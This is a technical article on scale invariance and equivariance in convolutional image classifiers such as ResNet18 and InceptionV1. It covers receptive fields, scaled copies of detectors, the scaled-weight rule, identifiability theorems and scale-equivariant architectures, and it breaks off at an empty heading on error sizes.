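# Scale invariance and equivariance in convolutional image classifiers and how to test them

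## What scale equivariance and invariance mean in a convolutional network

In computer vision, a system is scale invariant if it gives the same answer for an object whatever its size in the image. Scale equivariance is a looser property, which requires only that the output change predictably with the object's size. Both matter for image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of categories, because an object's size in a photograph depends on the camera's distance and lens as much as on the object. If the same dog is 50 pixels wide in one photograph and 100 pixels wide in another, the scale factor s between them is 2. Every length doubles, and the dog covers four times as many pixels. The correct label is the same for both photographs, but almost every number a classifier computes before it outputs a label may differ.

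Much of the research on this problem concerns convolutional neural networks, often InceptionV1 or ResNet18. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network built for an image-recognition contest. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual networks, of which ResNet18 is the smallest. Researchers study versions trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

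### Layers, channels and receptive fields

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a stack of number grids (for the image itself, one grid each for red, green and blue) and puts out a new stack. It does so with filters, small blocks of weights covering perhaps 3 × 3 positions. The layer lays a filter over one position of the incoming stack, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and writes the total at the matching position of a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. For an input x with channels k and a filter w, the result at position p is

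$$(x \star w)(p) = \sum_q \sum_k x_k(q)\, w_k(q - p).$$

A ReLU then usually sets negative totals to zero. The resulting grid is a channel, which holds the outputs of the same detector at every position. A neuron is one position in one channel.

The stride is the step by which the filter moves. With stride 2, the filter skips every other position, so the next grid has half the resolution. Pooling also shrinks the grid, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small window. InceptionV1 and ResNet18 both take a 224 × 224 pixel image and halve the grid five times, to 7 × 7. As the grid shrinks, the number of channels grows, in ResNet18 from 64 to 512.

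Each neuron depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. For a plain chain of layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $t_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} t_i.$$

Every stride of 2 therefore doubles the width that each later filter adds to the receptive field. For ResNet18, the formula gives fields 43, 99, 211 and 435 pixels wide at the ends of the four stages, so the last field is wider than the image. These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve and that only a fraction of the nominal field has a real effect. A neuron with a 99-pixel field may therefore respond mainly to a much smaller area.

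InceptionV1 and ResNet18 differ in how they combine information from receptive fields of different widths. An Inception module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling step in parallel, then concatenates their outputs as separate channels. The first module outputs 256 channels, with receptive fields from 27 to 59 pixels wide. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out that a layer in a network with parallel paths has a smallest and a largest receptive field, so no single width describes it.

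ResNet18 adds where InceptionV1 sets side by side. Each of its blocks computes something new from its input with two 3 × 3 convolutions, then adds the input back, channel by channel. This addition is the residual sum. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, uses the names In for the block's input, Pre for the computed output and Post for the total after a ReLU:

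$$\text{Post}_c = \text{ReLU}(\text{In}_c + \text{Pre}_c).$$

The index c is the same throughout, so channel 80 of In and channel 80 of Pre end up in one grid. The two have had different amounts of processing, so in the second block of ResNet18's second stage, the widest receptive field is 67 pixels for In and 99 for Pre. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) found that some channels carry the input through a block unchanged, some overwrite it and some mix the two. A channel that mixes them can hold both a smaller and a larger version of a pattern.

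### The definitions

Let x be an image, g a transformation such as enlargement by s = 2, and f a network or some part of one. Then f is equivariant to g if there is a map $M_g$ such that

$$f(g \cdot x) = M_g\, f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

In a scale-equivariant network, rescaling the image and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then applying $M_g$. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write this equality as an approximation, which is more realistic for trained networks.

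Equivariance requires one $M_g$ to work for all images. If every image could have its own map, any function would be equivariant. When f is invertible, a single map always exists, because one can recover the image from f(x), rescale it and run f again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore also want the map to be simple, for instance linear. When f is not invertible, equivariance has a testable consequence that Cohen and Welling (2016) spell out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*: two images with the same representation must still share a representation after both undergo g. They also require the maps to combine as the transformations do, so that applying the map for s = 2 twice equals applying the map for s = 4.

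Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $M_g$ is the identity, so f(g·x) = f(x). The final label should be invariant, but Cohen and Welling argue that a layer of invariant features inside the network loses the information needed to check whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. For example, a channel that responds identically to eyes of every size cannot help check whether an eye is in proportion to a muzzle.

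The transformation g can rescale the whole image or a single object. Enlarging a whole photograph of a dog also enlarges the lawn behind it and pushes the edges out of the frame. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) instead resizes one object against a background of fixed size, which is closer to what happens when a dog walks towards the camera. A classifier should keep its label in both cases, but passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

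### Why convolution copes with shifts and not with sizes

Convolution is equivariant to translation, and the proof takes one line. Shift the image by t and substitute q + t for q in the sum:

$$\sum_q x(q - t)\, w(q - p) = \sum_q x(q)\, w(q - (p - t)) = (x \star w)(p - t).$$

The new output is the old output shifted by t. Cohen and Welling give this derivation and show that ReLUs and sums of equivariant maps preserve equivariance, so the residual sum does too.

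In practice, image borders and stride both break shift equivariance. At the borders, a shift pushes part of the image out of the frame. The effect of stride is subtler, and *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates it with the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking the larger of each neighbouring pair and keeping every second result gives 1, 3, 5. If the signal is shifted by one place, so that it begins 1, 2, 3, the same operation gives 2, 4, 6, which is not a shift of the first output. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) attributes the problem to discarding alternate values rather than to taking the maximum, and average pooling and strided convolution have the same problem. A shift of two places would have moved the output by exactly one place. ResNet18 halves the resolution five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels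 are certain to preserve equivariance, apart from border effects.

For a change of size the proof fails at the outset. Treat the image as continuous, enlarge it by s, and substitute as before. The response at p becomes

$$\int x(q/s)\, w(q - p)\, dq = s^2 \int x(q)\, w\big(s(q - p/s)\big)\, dq.$$

Apart from the factor s², this is the response of the original image, at position p/s, to a filter shrunk by s. Enlarging the dog is therefore like shrinking the filter that detects it, and the network has no shrunken filter unless training has produced one. Cohen and Welling find the same for rotation. They conclude that if an ordinary network happens to learn transformed copies of a filter, the stack of channels is equivariant although no single channel is. This carries over to scale, with the added difficulty that shrinking an image destroys detail.

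Training may encourage the network to learn such copies. He et al. randomly resized each training image so that its shorter side was between 256 and 480 pixels, then cropped a 224-pixel square from it. The same dog could appear at sizes differing by a factor of almost 1.9. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network handles this variation by learning scaled copies or in some other way.

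### Invariant labels, invariant channels and scaled copies

People use "scale invariance" for several properties that can occur separately. A prediction is invariant if, for example, the label stays "dog" when the size changes. Invariant predictions are little evidence about the layers inside the network, since a classifier that labelled every image "dog" would also make them. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) states the general rule that an invariant prediction does not require every layer to be invariant, but once the whole output of one layer is invariant, so is everything computed from it.

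A hidden channel is invariant if it responds about equally to its pattern at either size. The label may still change, because it also depends on hundreds of other channels. A network can produce an invariant channel in more than one way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses the analogous case of dog heads facing left and right. A network could respond to both by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. InceptionV1 instead has a separate detector for each direction and a unit that responds to either, a pattern the paper calls "unioning over cases". Both designs produce an invariant unit, but only the second builds it from copies of the same detector, one for each direction.

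A scaled copy is a channel that responds to an enlarged or shrunken pattern as another channel responds to the original. Rescaling the image moves activity from one member of a family of scaled copies to the next, so the family as a whole is equivariant, although no single member is invariant. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, finds the clearest families among rotated copies, such as curve detectors in ten orientations. The article treats families of copies as one special form of equivariance, since $M_g$ could also mix channels in ways that leave no recognisable copies. It also notes that scaled copies usually sit in different layers, with detectors for small circles early in InceptionV1 and for large ones later. A test confined to one layer would therefore miss such a family.

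### Two ring detectors

For example, suppose a network has a channel A that responds most strongly to a bright ring of radius 4 pixels and a channel B that responds most strongly to one of radius 8 pixels. Each channel's response is $5^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of doublings between the ring's radius and the channel's optimal radius. The response is therefore 1 at the optimal radius and 0.2 at half or twice that radius. All rings are centred in the image, so rescaling does not move them.

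| Ring radius (pixels) | A (prefers 4) | B (prefers 8) | Larger of A and B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 5.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Enlarging the 4-pixel ring by s = 2 changes the channel readings from (1.00, 0.20) to (0.20, 1.00), so neither channel is invariant. A later unit that takes the larger of the two readings outputs 1.00 for both rings, so it is invariant for this pair. At sizes between the two, its output drops to 0.67, which a test at only those two sizes would miss. Adding the channels gives a flatter response, from 1.20 to 1.34 over the same range. Every block of ResNet18 includes an addition of this kind, and Longon hypothesizes that it works this way in some channels, with the small copy in In and the large copy in Pre.

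The pair (A, B) is not equivariant, because no fixed linear map $M_g$ predicts both new readings from the old ones at every size. Swapping the two readings works for the step from radius 4 to radius 8, but for the step from 8 to 16 it predicts (1.00, 0.20), while the true readings are (0.00, 0.20). B's new reading always equals A's old one, but predicting A's new reading requires the old reading of a detector for radius 2, which the pair lacks. No fixed weighted sum of A and B can replace that detector. Weights that are correct for the rings of radius 2 and 4 predict a value below −20 for the ring of radius 8, where the true value is almost zero.

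A finite family of scaled copies can be equivariant over at most part of the size range, because sizes run from the pixel to the frame and do not wrap around. Adding a third detector for radius 16 would raise the family's upper limit but not remove it. Rotations do wrap around, so ten curve detectors can form a closed circle in which a full turn leads back to the start. Real families may also have gaps. Olah and colleagues report "holes" where a transformed copy is missing.

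The table doesn't show how A and B produce their responses. One possible mechanism is stride, which can halve the resolution of the grid. At half resolution, a ring of radius 8 pixels spans as many cells as a ring of radius 4 does at full resolution, so a later layer could reuse the same arrangement of weights if its input channels were also scaled copies. The two detectors would then have scaled circuitry, meaning features that are scaled copies, joined by weights that match after adjusting for scale. But B could also produce the same responses with unrelated weights.

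### Feature visualisation, ablation and circuits

Feature visualisation produces an image that activates a chosen neuron or channel as strongly as possible. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the activation and adjusts the pixels accordingly. This alone tends to produce fine-grained noise, so researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random between steps, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains. Random rescaling favours patterns that work at several sizes, which is a problem when studying the effect of size. The finished image may also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) found that standard networks process these synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones, so a channel's response to them is weak evidence about its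 response to photographs.

Ablation replaces a channel's activation with a fixed value to find out what the network loses. Longon averages the activation of the channel's central neuron over the ImageNet validation images, writes that average into every position of the channel and measures the accuracy again. Removing almost any channel may reduce accuracy, so the loss should be compared with the loss from removing the same number of other channels. Ablation can show that performance depends on a channel, but not which property of the channel is responsible.

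A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a grid of weights, for example 5 × 5, and each weight gives the effect of the earlier channel on the later one at one relative position. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues read simple algorithms from these grids. This method works best when each channel represents one thing, but some channels represent several. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels. Longon writes that the small and large features in ResNet18 "must also have correspondingly scaled circuitry", but did not examine the weights. "Must" is too strong, because the ring detectors show that similar responses can come from different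 connections.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The available evidence bears on different properties from this list, and a result about one of them does not transfer automatically to another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Which layers and weights would make a network scale equivariant, and what prevents exactness on a pixel grid? |
| Networks built for the purpose | How close does a designed symmetry come to holding in practice, and does it improve results? |
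| Accuracy on rescaled images | Does the label survive a change of size? |
| Comparison of hidden layers | Does one simple map $M_g$ link a layer's activations before and after rescaling, for all images? |
| Single-channel responses and ablation | Does a channel respond to one pattern at several sizes, and does accuracy depend on it? |
| Weights | Do detectors for different sizes have matching connections? |
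| Learned dictionaries of features (directions across many channels, found by a second model) | Are there scaled copies that no single channel reveals? |

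## What mathematics says about scale symmetry in layers and weights

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position, and three more quarter turns restore the original. Such transformations form a group because any two combine into another of the same kind and each has an inverse. Cohen and Welling built their equivariant networks for groups of this kind.

Shrinking an image has no inverse. A 224 × 224 image holds 50,176 values per colour and a 112 × 112 version holds only 12,544, so many different originals shrink to the same small image. In *Deep Scale-spaces*, Worrall and Welling (2019) therefore treat rescaling as a semigroup, a family of transformations that can be combined but need not have inverses. They consider only shrinking, because a true enlargement would need fine detail that the pixels do not contain. Enlarging an image within a fixed frame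 also loses information. To enlarge by s = 2, for instance, Longon crops each image to its central 112 × 112 pixels and interpolates them back up to 224 × 224, which discards three quarters of the picture.

Halving an image twice should give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step, and this depends on the blur. Halving an image without creating false patterns involves blurring it and then keeping every second pixel. Worrall and Welling use a Gaussian blur because the variances of successive Gaussian blurs add. Suppose the image already has a blur of variance t. The first halving adds 3t, for a total of 4t, which equals t in the units of the new grid because all lengths have halved. The second halving adds 3t in the new units, or 12t in the old ones. Together the two steps add 15t, the same amount that a single reduction to a quarter requires (16t − t).

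Most resizing software lacks this property. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, points out that two reductions by half generally differ from one reduction to a quarter. Bilinear resizing with the usual anti-aliasing is an easy case to work out. Along one axis, halving gives each new pixel a weighted average of four old ones, with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1 eighths. Doing this twice and reducing once to a quarter give these weights, in sixty-fourths:

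| Method | Weights on ten neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|
| Half, then half again | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6, 3, 1 |
| A quarter in one step | 0, 2, 6, 10, 14, 14, 10, 6, 2, 0 |

Shocher derives a family of resizing operators from the optics of the camera. Applying two of them in turn is equivalent to resizing once by the product of their factors, except when a reduction comes before an enlargement, because the enlargement cannot restore the detail that the reduction removed. In experiments on networks, if applying the map for s = 1/2 twice gives a different result from applying the map for s = 1/4 once, the cause may be the resizing method rather than the network.

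### When an equivariant map exists

As Cohen and Welling noted, if a layer is equivariant, two images with the same features must still share their features after both undergo g. The converse is also true, and Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, makes it the basis of a general theory. A map $M_g$ exists exactly when

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g \cdot x_1) = f(g \cdot x_2).$$

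The proof defines $M_g$ as the rule that takes f(x) to f(g·x). The condition ensures that if two images have the same features, they still have the same features as each other after rescaling, so the rule never assigns two different results to the same features.

A simple layer shows how shrinking and enlarging differ here. Let f replace each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels then has the same features as a plain grey image. If we shrink both images by the same block averaging, both become plain grey, so their features still match. For this kind of shrinking, block averaging itself maps the features of any image to the features of its shrunken version. If we instead enlarge both images by s = 2, repeating each pixel, each square of the checkerboard fills a whole block. The layer then outputs alternating black and white for the checkerboard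 and grey for the other image, and no map of any kind can produce both outputs from the same features.

Sun gives the linear version of the condition. If the layer multiplies the image by a matrix W, and the transformation is also a matrix g, a linear $M_g$ exists exactly when g maps the kernel of W (the set of images that W maps to zero) into itself. The difference between the checkerboard and the grey image lies in that kernel, and enlarging moves it out of the kernel. Sun concludes that discarding information is a problem only when the transformation turns the discarded information into something the layer would have kept, as enlarging does with fine detail.

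The argument is correct but limited in two ways. Sun observes that the maps automatically combine as the transformations do, since $M_h M_g f(x) = M_h f(g \cdot x) = f(hg \cdot x)$, but if the resizing steps do not combine, neither do the maps. The condition also concerns exact equality, so it holds trivially for a layer that always gives different photographs different activations.

A more useful question is whether two images with nearly the same activations still have nearly the same activations after both are transformed. Sun tested this on four trained vision networks by taking the 1% of image pairs whose outputs were closest and counting how many were still that close after a transformation. Between 25% and 46% of these pairs stayed close after a change in hue, and between 58% and 82% after blurring, compared with 1% expected by chance. The condition therefore held approximately, and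 it held better for blurring, which tends to make different images more alike anyway. Sun did not test rescaling, which combines a blur with a change of position.

The map from a layer's activations before rescaling to those after can also exist without being linear. In one of Sun's examples, the layer keeps a number u and the transformed feature is (u² − 1)/√2, so u determines the transformed feature, but no linear function of u gives it. Similarly, a ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, only among images that switch on the same set of ReLUs. Rescaling can change which ReLUs an image switches on, and a single matrix would have to be right for every such change. A poor linear fit between a layer's activations before and after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the layer has lost information.

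### The scaled-weight rule

Suppose a channel a computes its response from input channels $x_k$ with kernels $w_k$. A second channel a′ has inputs $x'_k$ that are scaled copies of these: for the enlarged image, $x'_k$ has at position q the value that $x_k$ had at q/s for the original. What weights would make a′ a scaled copy of a? The answer is

$$w'_k(v) = s^{-2}\, w_k(v/s).$$

To check it, write out the response of a′ to the enlarged image and substitute q = su:

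$$\int \sum_k x_k(q/s)\, s^{-2} w_k\!\left(\frac{q-p}{s}\right) dq = \int \sum_k x_k(u)\, w_k(u - p/s)\, du = a(p/s).$$

The new kernel is s times as wide, and the factor $s^{-2}$ makes up for the larger area it sums over. With the same bias, a ReLU preserves the match. The same argument applies to the next layer, with a and a′ as inputs, so a whole circuit can have a scaled copy.

Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling-Translation-Equivariant Networks with Decomposed Convolutional Filters*, prove a stronger statement for networks in which every hidden layer has an explicit scale index. Such a network is equivariant if and only if its weights follow this rule, though a filter may also combine inputs of several scales as long as only their relative scale matters. The "only if" part depends on their definition of equivariance, in which rescaling the image must shift the activations along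 the scale index. An ordinary network has no such index, so the theorem does not constrain its weights.

On a pixel grid, s = 2 is the easiest case. Here is a 3 × 3 kernel that detects small bright spots, with its scaled version:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 8 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & -1\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ -1 & 0 & 8 & 0 & -1\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

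The nine weights keep their values and spread out over a 5 × 5 grid. The factor of 1/4 disappears because the sum still has nine terms. Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders (2021) prove in *DISCO* that this spreading is the exact solution for whole-number factors, and that no kernel is exact for all images at any other factor, such as 1.5.

A single 3 × 3 filter is too small to hold the spread-out kernel, but two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 positions. The first layer could copy the input into four intermediate channels, each shifted one step along a different diagonal. The second layer can then reach all nine required positions from those copies. The ReLU between the layers changes nothing if the inputs are non-negative. But this takes four intermediate channels for every input channel, and a ResNet18 block has only as many intermediate channels as outputs, so it could do this exactly for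 only a fraction of its inputs. Neither layer's 3 × 3 grid would look like the original kernel, which makes such a copy hard to recognise from the weights of one layer.

Stride makes things much simpler. If the later layer's grid is s times coarser, position m on it lies at position sm on the finer grid. The value of $x'_k$ at position m on its grid for the enlarged image therefore equals the value of $x_k$ at position m on its own grid for the original, so the same kernel works unchanged.

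ResNet18 would need both cases at once. Under Longon's hypothesis, the small copy in In and the large copy in Pre must lie on the same grid, because the block adds them position by position. In the second block of the second stage, In comes from an earlier block whose first convolution takes a 56 × 56 input and whose second takes a 28 × 28 input. Both convolutions that produce Pre take 28 × 28 inputs. For s = 2, the first convolutions of the two blocks could use the same kernel, since their input grids differ by a factor of 2. The second convolutions have the same input grid, so the larger version would need weights spread over 5 × 5 positions, which a 3 × 3 filter cannot hold unless only its central weight matters. Leaving aside the earlier block's own shortcut, an exact layer-by-layer copy at s = 2 is therefore impossible in general. An approximate copy, or one at another scale factor,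 is still possible.

### From an equivariant network to equivariant layers

Researchers who study trained networks usually want to infer properties of the layers from the network's behaviour, which is the reverse of the reasoning so far. In general, behaviour implies very little about the layers, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" is scale-invariant whatever its earlier layers do.

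Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that, under certain assumptions, if a network as a whole is exactly equivariant to a group of transformations, then every layer is equivariant for some action of the group on the hidden activations. The main assumption is identifiability, meaning that any other weights that give exactly the same function differ only by trivial changes, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. The theorem allows for inactive and duplicate neurons by requiring identifiability only of the smaller network that remains without them. It must also be possible to absorb a transformation of the input into the first layer's weights, and a transformation of the output into the last layer's.

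The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a fully connected network with weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on, whose output is invariant to mirroring. Let g be the matrix that mirrors an image. Mirroring the image first and then applying $W_1$ is the same as using the weights $W_1 g$ on the original image. Because the output is invariant, the network with $W_1 g$ computes the same function as the network with $W_1$. Identifiability then implies that the two sets of weights differ only by reordering neurons, so there are permutation matrices $P_1$, $P_2$, ... with

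$$W_1 g = P_1 W_1, \qquad W_2 P_1 = P_2 W_2,$$

and so on through the network. The first equation means that mirroring all the first-layer filters only changes their order, so every filter is either symmetric or has a mirrored partner. The later equations state the same for the connections between layers. This is the kind of result one would want for scale, with scaled copies and matching weights in place of mirrored ones.

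Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks classified the images, and others (autoencoders) reproduced them. During the second half of training, an extra penalty encouraged equivariance to left-right mirroring. The first layer's nonlinearity was either tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Using random noise as input, the researchers then fitted a linear map from the activations for an input to those for its mirror image, and measured the error on fresh noise. The table gives the median relative errors, with up-down mirroring for comparison.

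| Measured after | Mirroring | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| First layer | up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Second linear layer | left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Second linear layer | up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Tanh networks are known to be identifiable, and their first layers were close to equivariant. Most of their filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed. The GELU autoencoder had an error of 0.40 after the first layer but only 0.11 after the second linear layer. Shahverdi and colleagues attribute this to the identity σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, which holds for GELU. A filter and its negative can together pass a signal through the nonlinearity unchanged, so the network can be equivariant across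 two layers without having mirrored filters in the first. The same identity holds for ReLU, so ResNet18 can avoid the theorem's constraint in the same way.

A more basic reason the theorem does not cover rescaling is that its hidden actions are invertible, because the permutations come from a group. Suppose two images x₁ and x₂ differ only in fine detail that shrinking removes, so that g·x₁ = g·x₂. If a layer f has an invertible map $M_g$ for shrinking, then $M_g f(x_1) = M_g f(x_2)$, and undoing $M_g$ gives f(x₁) = f(x₂). The layer must therefore ignore all the detail that shrinking would remove, which is impossible for an early layer that responds to fine texture.

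Identifiability is also uncertain for ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons each has a region of identifiable weights. But they also construct regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. These results are for fully connected networks, and nobody has shown which kind of region ResNet18's trained weights belong to. Shahverdi and colleagues leave skip connections, which produce ResNet18's residual sums, to future work. They expect these connections to make identifiability harder, since setting a residual block to zero changes the network's effective depth.

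Finally, the theorem assumes equivariance for all inputs, while a trained classifier is at best approximately invariant on photographs. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) describes how a network could be invariant on its data without transformed copies of its detectors. If every image contains a shape in both orientations, a detector for one orientation is enough. The paper suggests textures such as elephant skin as a realistic case. The same reasoning applies to size. If every photograph of an elephant shows both large and small wrinkles, a network could recognise elephants at many distances with a detector for one size of wrinkle.

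### Do scaled copies imply scaled circuitry?

Longon claims that scaled copies must have scaled circuitry. The scaled-weight rule proves the converse, that if the inputs are scaled copies and the weights are scaled to match, the outputs are also scaled copies. Scaled circuitry is therefore sufficient to produce scaled copies from scaled inputs, but a large-scale detector can arise in other ways.

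One way to build the large-scale detector is from the small-scale one. Suppose the small detector blurs the image with a Gaussian of variance t. Its scaled copy at s = 2 blurs the image with variance 4t. Since variances add, a later layer can produce exactly the same response as this copy by blurring the small detector's output with variance 3t. However, the later layer's connections are not a scaled copy of the small detector's, because its input comes from the small detector instead of the image and its kernel is √3 times as wide instead of twice as wide.

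In this example the match reappears if we multiply the two blurs together, because the image's net effect on the large detector is a blur of variance 4t. This always happens for linear detectors, because a linear detector's responses to all possible images determine its net weights from the image. Two linear detectors that are exact scaled copies must therefore have net weights that obey the scaled-weight rule. Longon's "must" is right for the net weights of linear detectors, but not for the connections between one layer and the next.

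With ReLUs in between, even this can fail. For example, the ring detectors from the previous section, A for a radius of 4 pixels and B for 8, could have circuits with little in common. A might have positive weights on the pixels of its ring and negative weights around them, while B might sum the ReLU outputs of small edge detectors placed around a circle. Both respond most strongly to a bright ring of the right size. If the edge detectors respond to edges of either polarity (bright to dark or dark to bright), B also responds to a dark ring on a bright background, which A does not. In any test that uses only bright rings, A and B would still look like scaled copies.

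Different weights can also give the same results on every image a network receives. Shocher shows this for resizing kernels. A camera's optics remove some of the finest patterns, so two kernels that differ only in how they treat those patterns give identical results on every image the camera records. The same holds for any linear filter, although 3 × 3 filters are too small to differ only in how they treat those patterns. In deeper layers, correlated channels have a similar effect. If two input channels always have equal activations on photographs, a detector with weights of 1 and 0 on them responds just like one with weights of 0 and 1. The weights of two scaled copies of a detector could differ in this way without changing the response to any photograph.

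These cases also show when the inference is valid. Suppose the inputs of the two detectors are exact scaled copies, on grids that let us compare them number by number, and the two outputs match before the ReLU. Then each image gives one linear equation, $\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, z_k = 0$, where z lists the input activations and k runs over every weight. If the images produce enough linearly independent sets of activations, the only solution is w′ = w. If we can compare the outputs only after the ReLU, only images that produce a positive response give an equation. In the second stage of ResNet18, a 3 × 3 filter over 128 channels has 1,152 weights, so it would take 1,152 independent sets of activations to force a match. A handful of synthetic images gives far too few equations, and comparing the responses to them doesn't show whether the inputs are scaled copies in the first place.

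## Networks built to be scale equivariant

An ordinary network such as ResNet18 may or may not learn scaled circuitry during training. Some researchers instead build it into the architecture by matching weights according to the scaled-weight rule. These networks can be used to find the score a sound test should return when scaled circuitry is present. That score isn't perfect, because even these networks are only approximately equivariant on a pixel grid.

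### How a scale convolution works

An ordinary convolution tries one filter at every position. A scale convolution also tries it at several sizes:

1. The layer stores one small template of trainable weights, w.
2. It resamples the template to several sizes, for example s = 1, √2 and 2, and divides the weights by s², as the scaled-weight rule requires. Training adjusts only the template, so all the copies change together.
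3. It convolves the image with each copy, which gives one grid of responses per size.
4. It stacks the grids, so every response has a scale index s as well as a position p.

For an image x, the response is

$$a(s, p) = \sum_q x(q)\, s^{-2}\, w\!\left(\frac{q-p}{s}\right).$$

If we enlarge the image by a factor c, the response that was at (s, p) moves to (cs, cp). The map $M_g$ is therefore known in advance. It enlarges each grid and moves it along the stack. Later layers work the same way on the stack, and their filters can act on one scale at a time or combine neighbouring scales.

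To get invariance, the network takes the maximum over the scale s. At each position, this keeps the strongest response and discards the scale that produced it. The resulting grid still grows with the image, so a classifier also needs to pool over positions.

As an example, take the detector for rings of radius 4 from the first section as the template, with copies at three sizes.

| Ring radius (pixels) | s = 1 | s = √2 | s = 2 | Maximum |
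|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5.7 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11.3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each enlargement by √2 moves the readings one column to the right, and a new reading enters on the left. At the listed radii, the maximum stays at 1.00 until the ring outgrows the largest copy. Between those radii it dips, to 0.90 at a radius of 4.8 pixels, compared with 0.67 for the pair of detectors in the first section.

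### Choosing the scales and resampling the template

Worrall and Welling restricted their networks to scale changes by factors of 2, where filter weights can be spread out exactly. Their network turns the image into a stack of increasingly blurred versions, then applies more widely spread filters to the blurrier ones. Halving the image moves its content one level along the stack. On Cityscapes, a test of labeling every pixel in a street scene, their network scored 64.8, against 50.0 for an ordinary residual network with the same number of channels. They caution that other published results are better, and that they shrank the ordinary network because of limited computing resources. A version whose filters combined several scales scored slightly lower, at 63.5.

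Factors of 2 are coarse steps for objects whose size varies continuously. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) allows any spacing between scales by writing each filter as a weighted sum of smooth functions (Hermite polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian). A formula gives these functions at every size, so training adjusts only the weights in the sum and doesn't require resizing images.

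Sosnovik and colleagues compared several scale-equivariant networks with an ordinary residual network on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 pixel photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network misclassified 11.5% of the test images. A scale-equivariant network with the same number of trainable weights misclassified 10.8%, or 8.5% if it also took the maximum over scale at several intermediate layers. A version whose filters combined neighbouring scales misclassified 14.1%, which they attribute to a larger equivariance error.

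Smooth functions lose accuracy when a small filter samples them at only a few pixels. In 2021, Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders, in *How to Transform Kernels for Scale-Convolutions*, fitted the filters to the pixel grid directly. With scales spaced by √2, the smallest kernel κ₁ is given and κ₂ is its spread-out version, so only the kernel between them is unknown. They chose the one that minimises

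$$\|L[x] \star \kappa_1 - L[x \star \kappa_{\sqrt2}]\|^2 + \|L[x] \star \kappa_{\sqrt2} - L[x \star \kappa_2]\|^2,$$

averaged over images, where L shrinks by √2. Each term compares shrinking before the convolution with shrinking after it. Spreading out the fitted kernel then gives those for 2√2, 4√2 and so on. They call the result DISCO, short for discrete scale convolutions.

### How large the errors are

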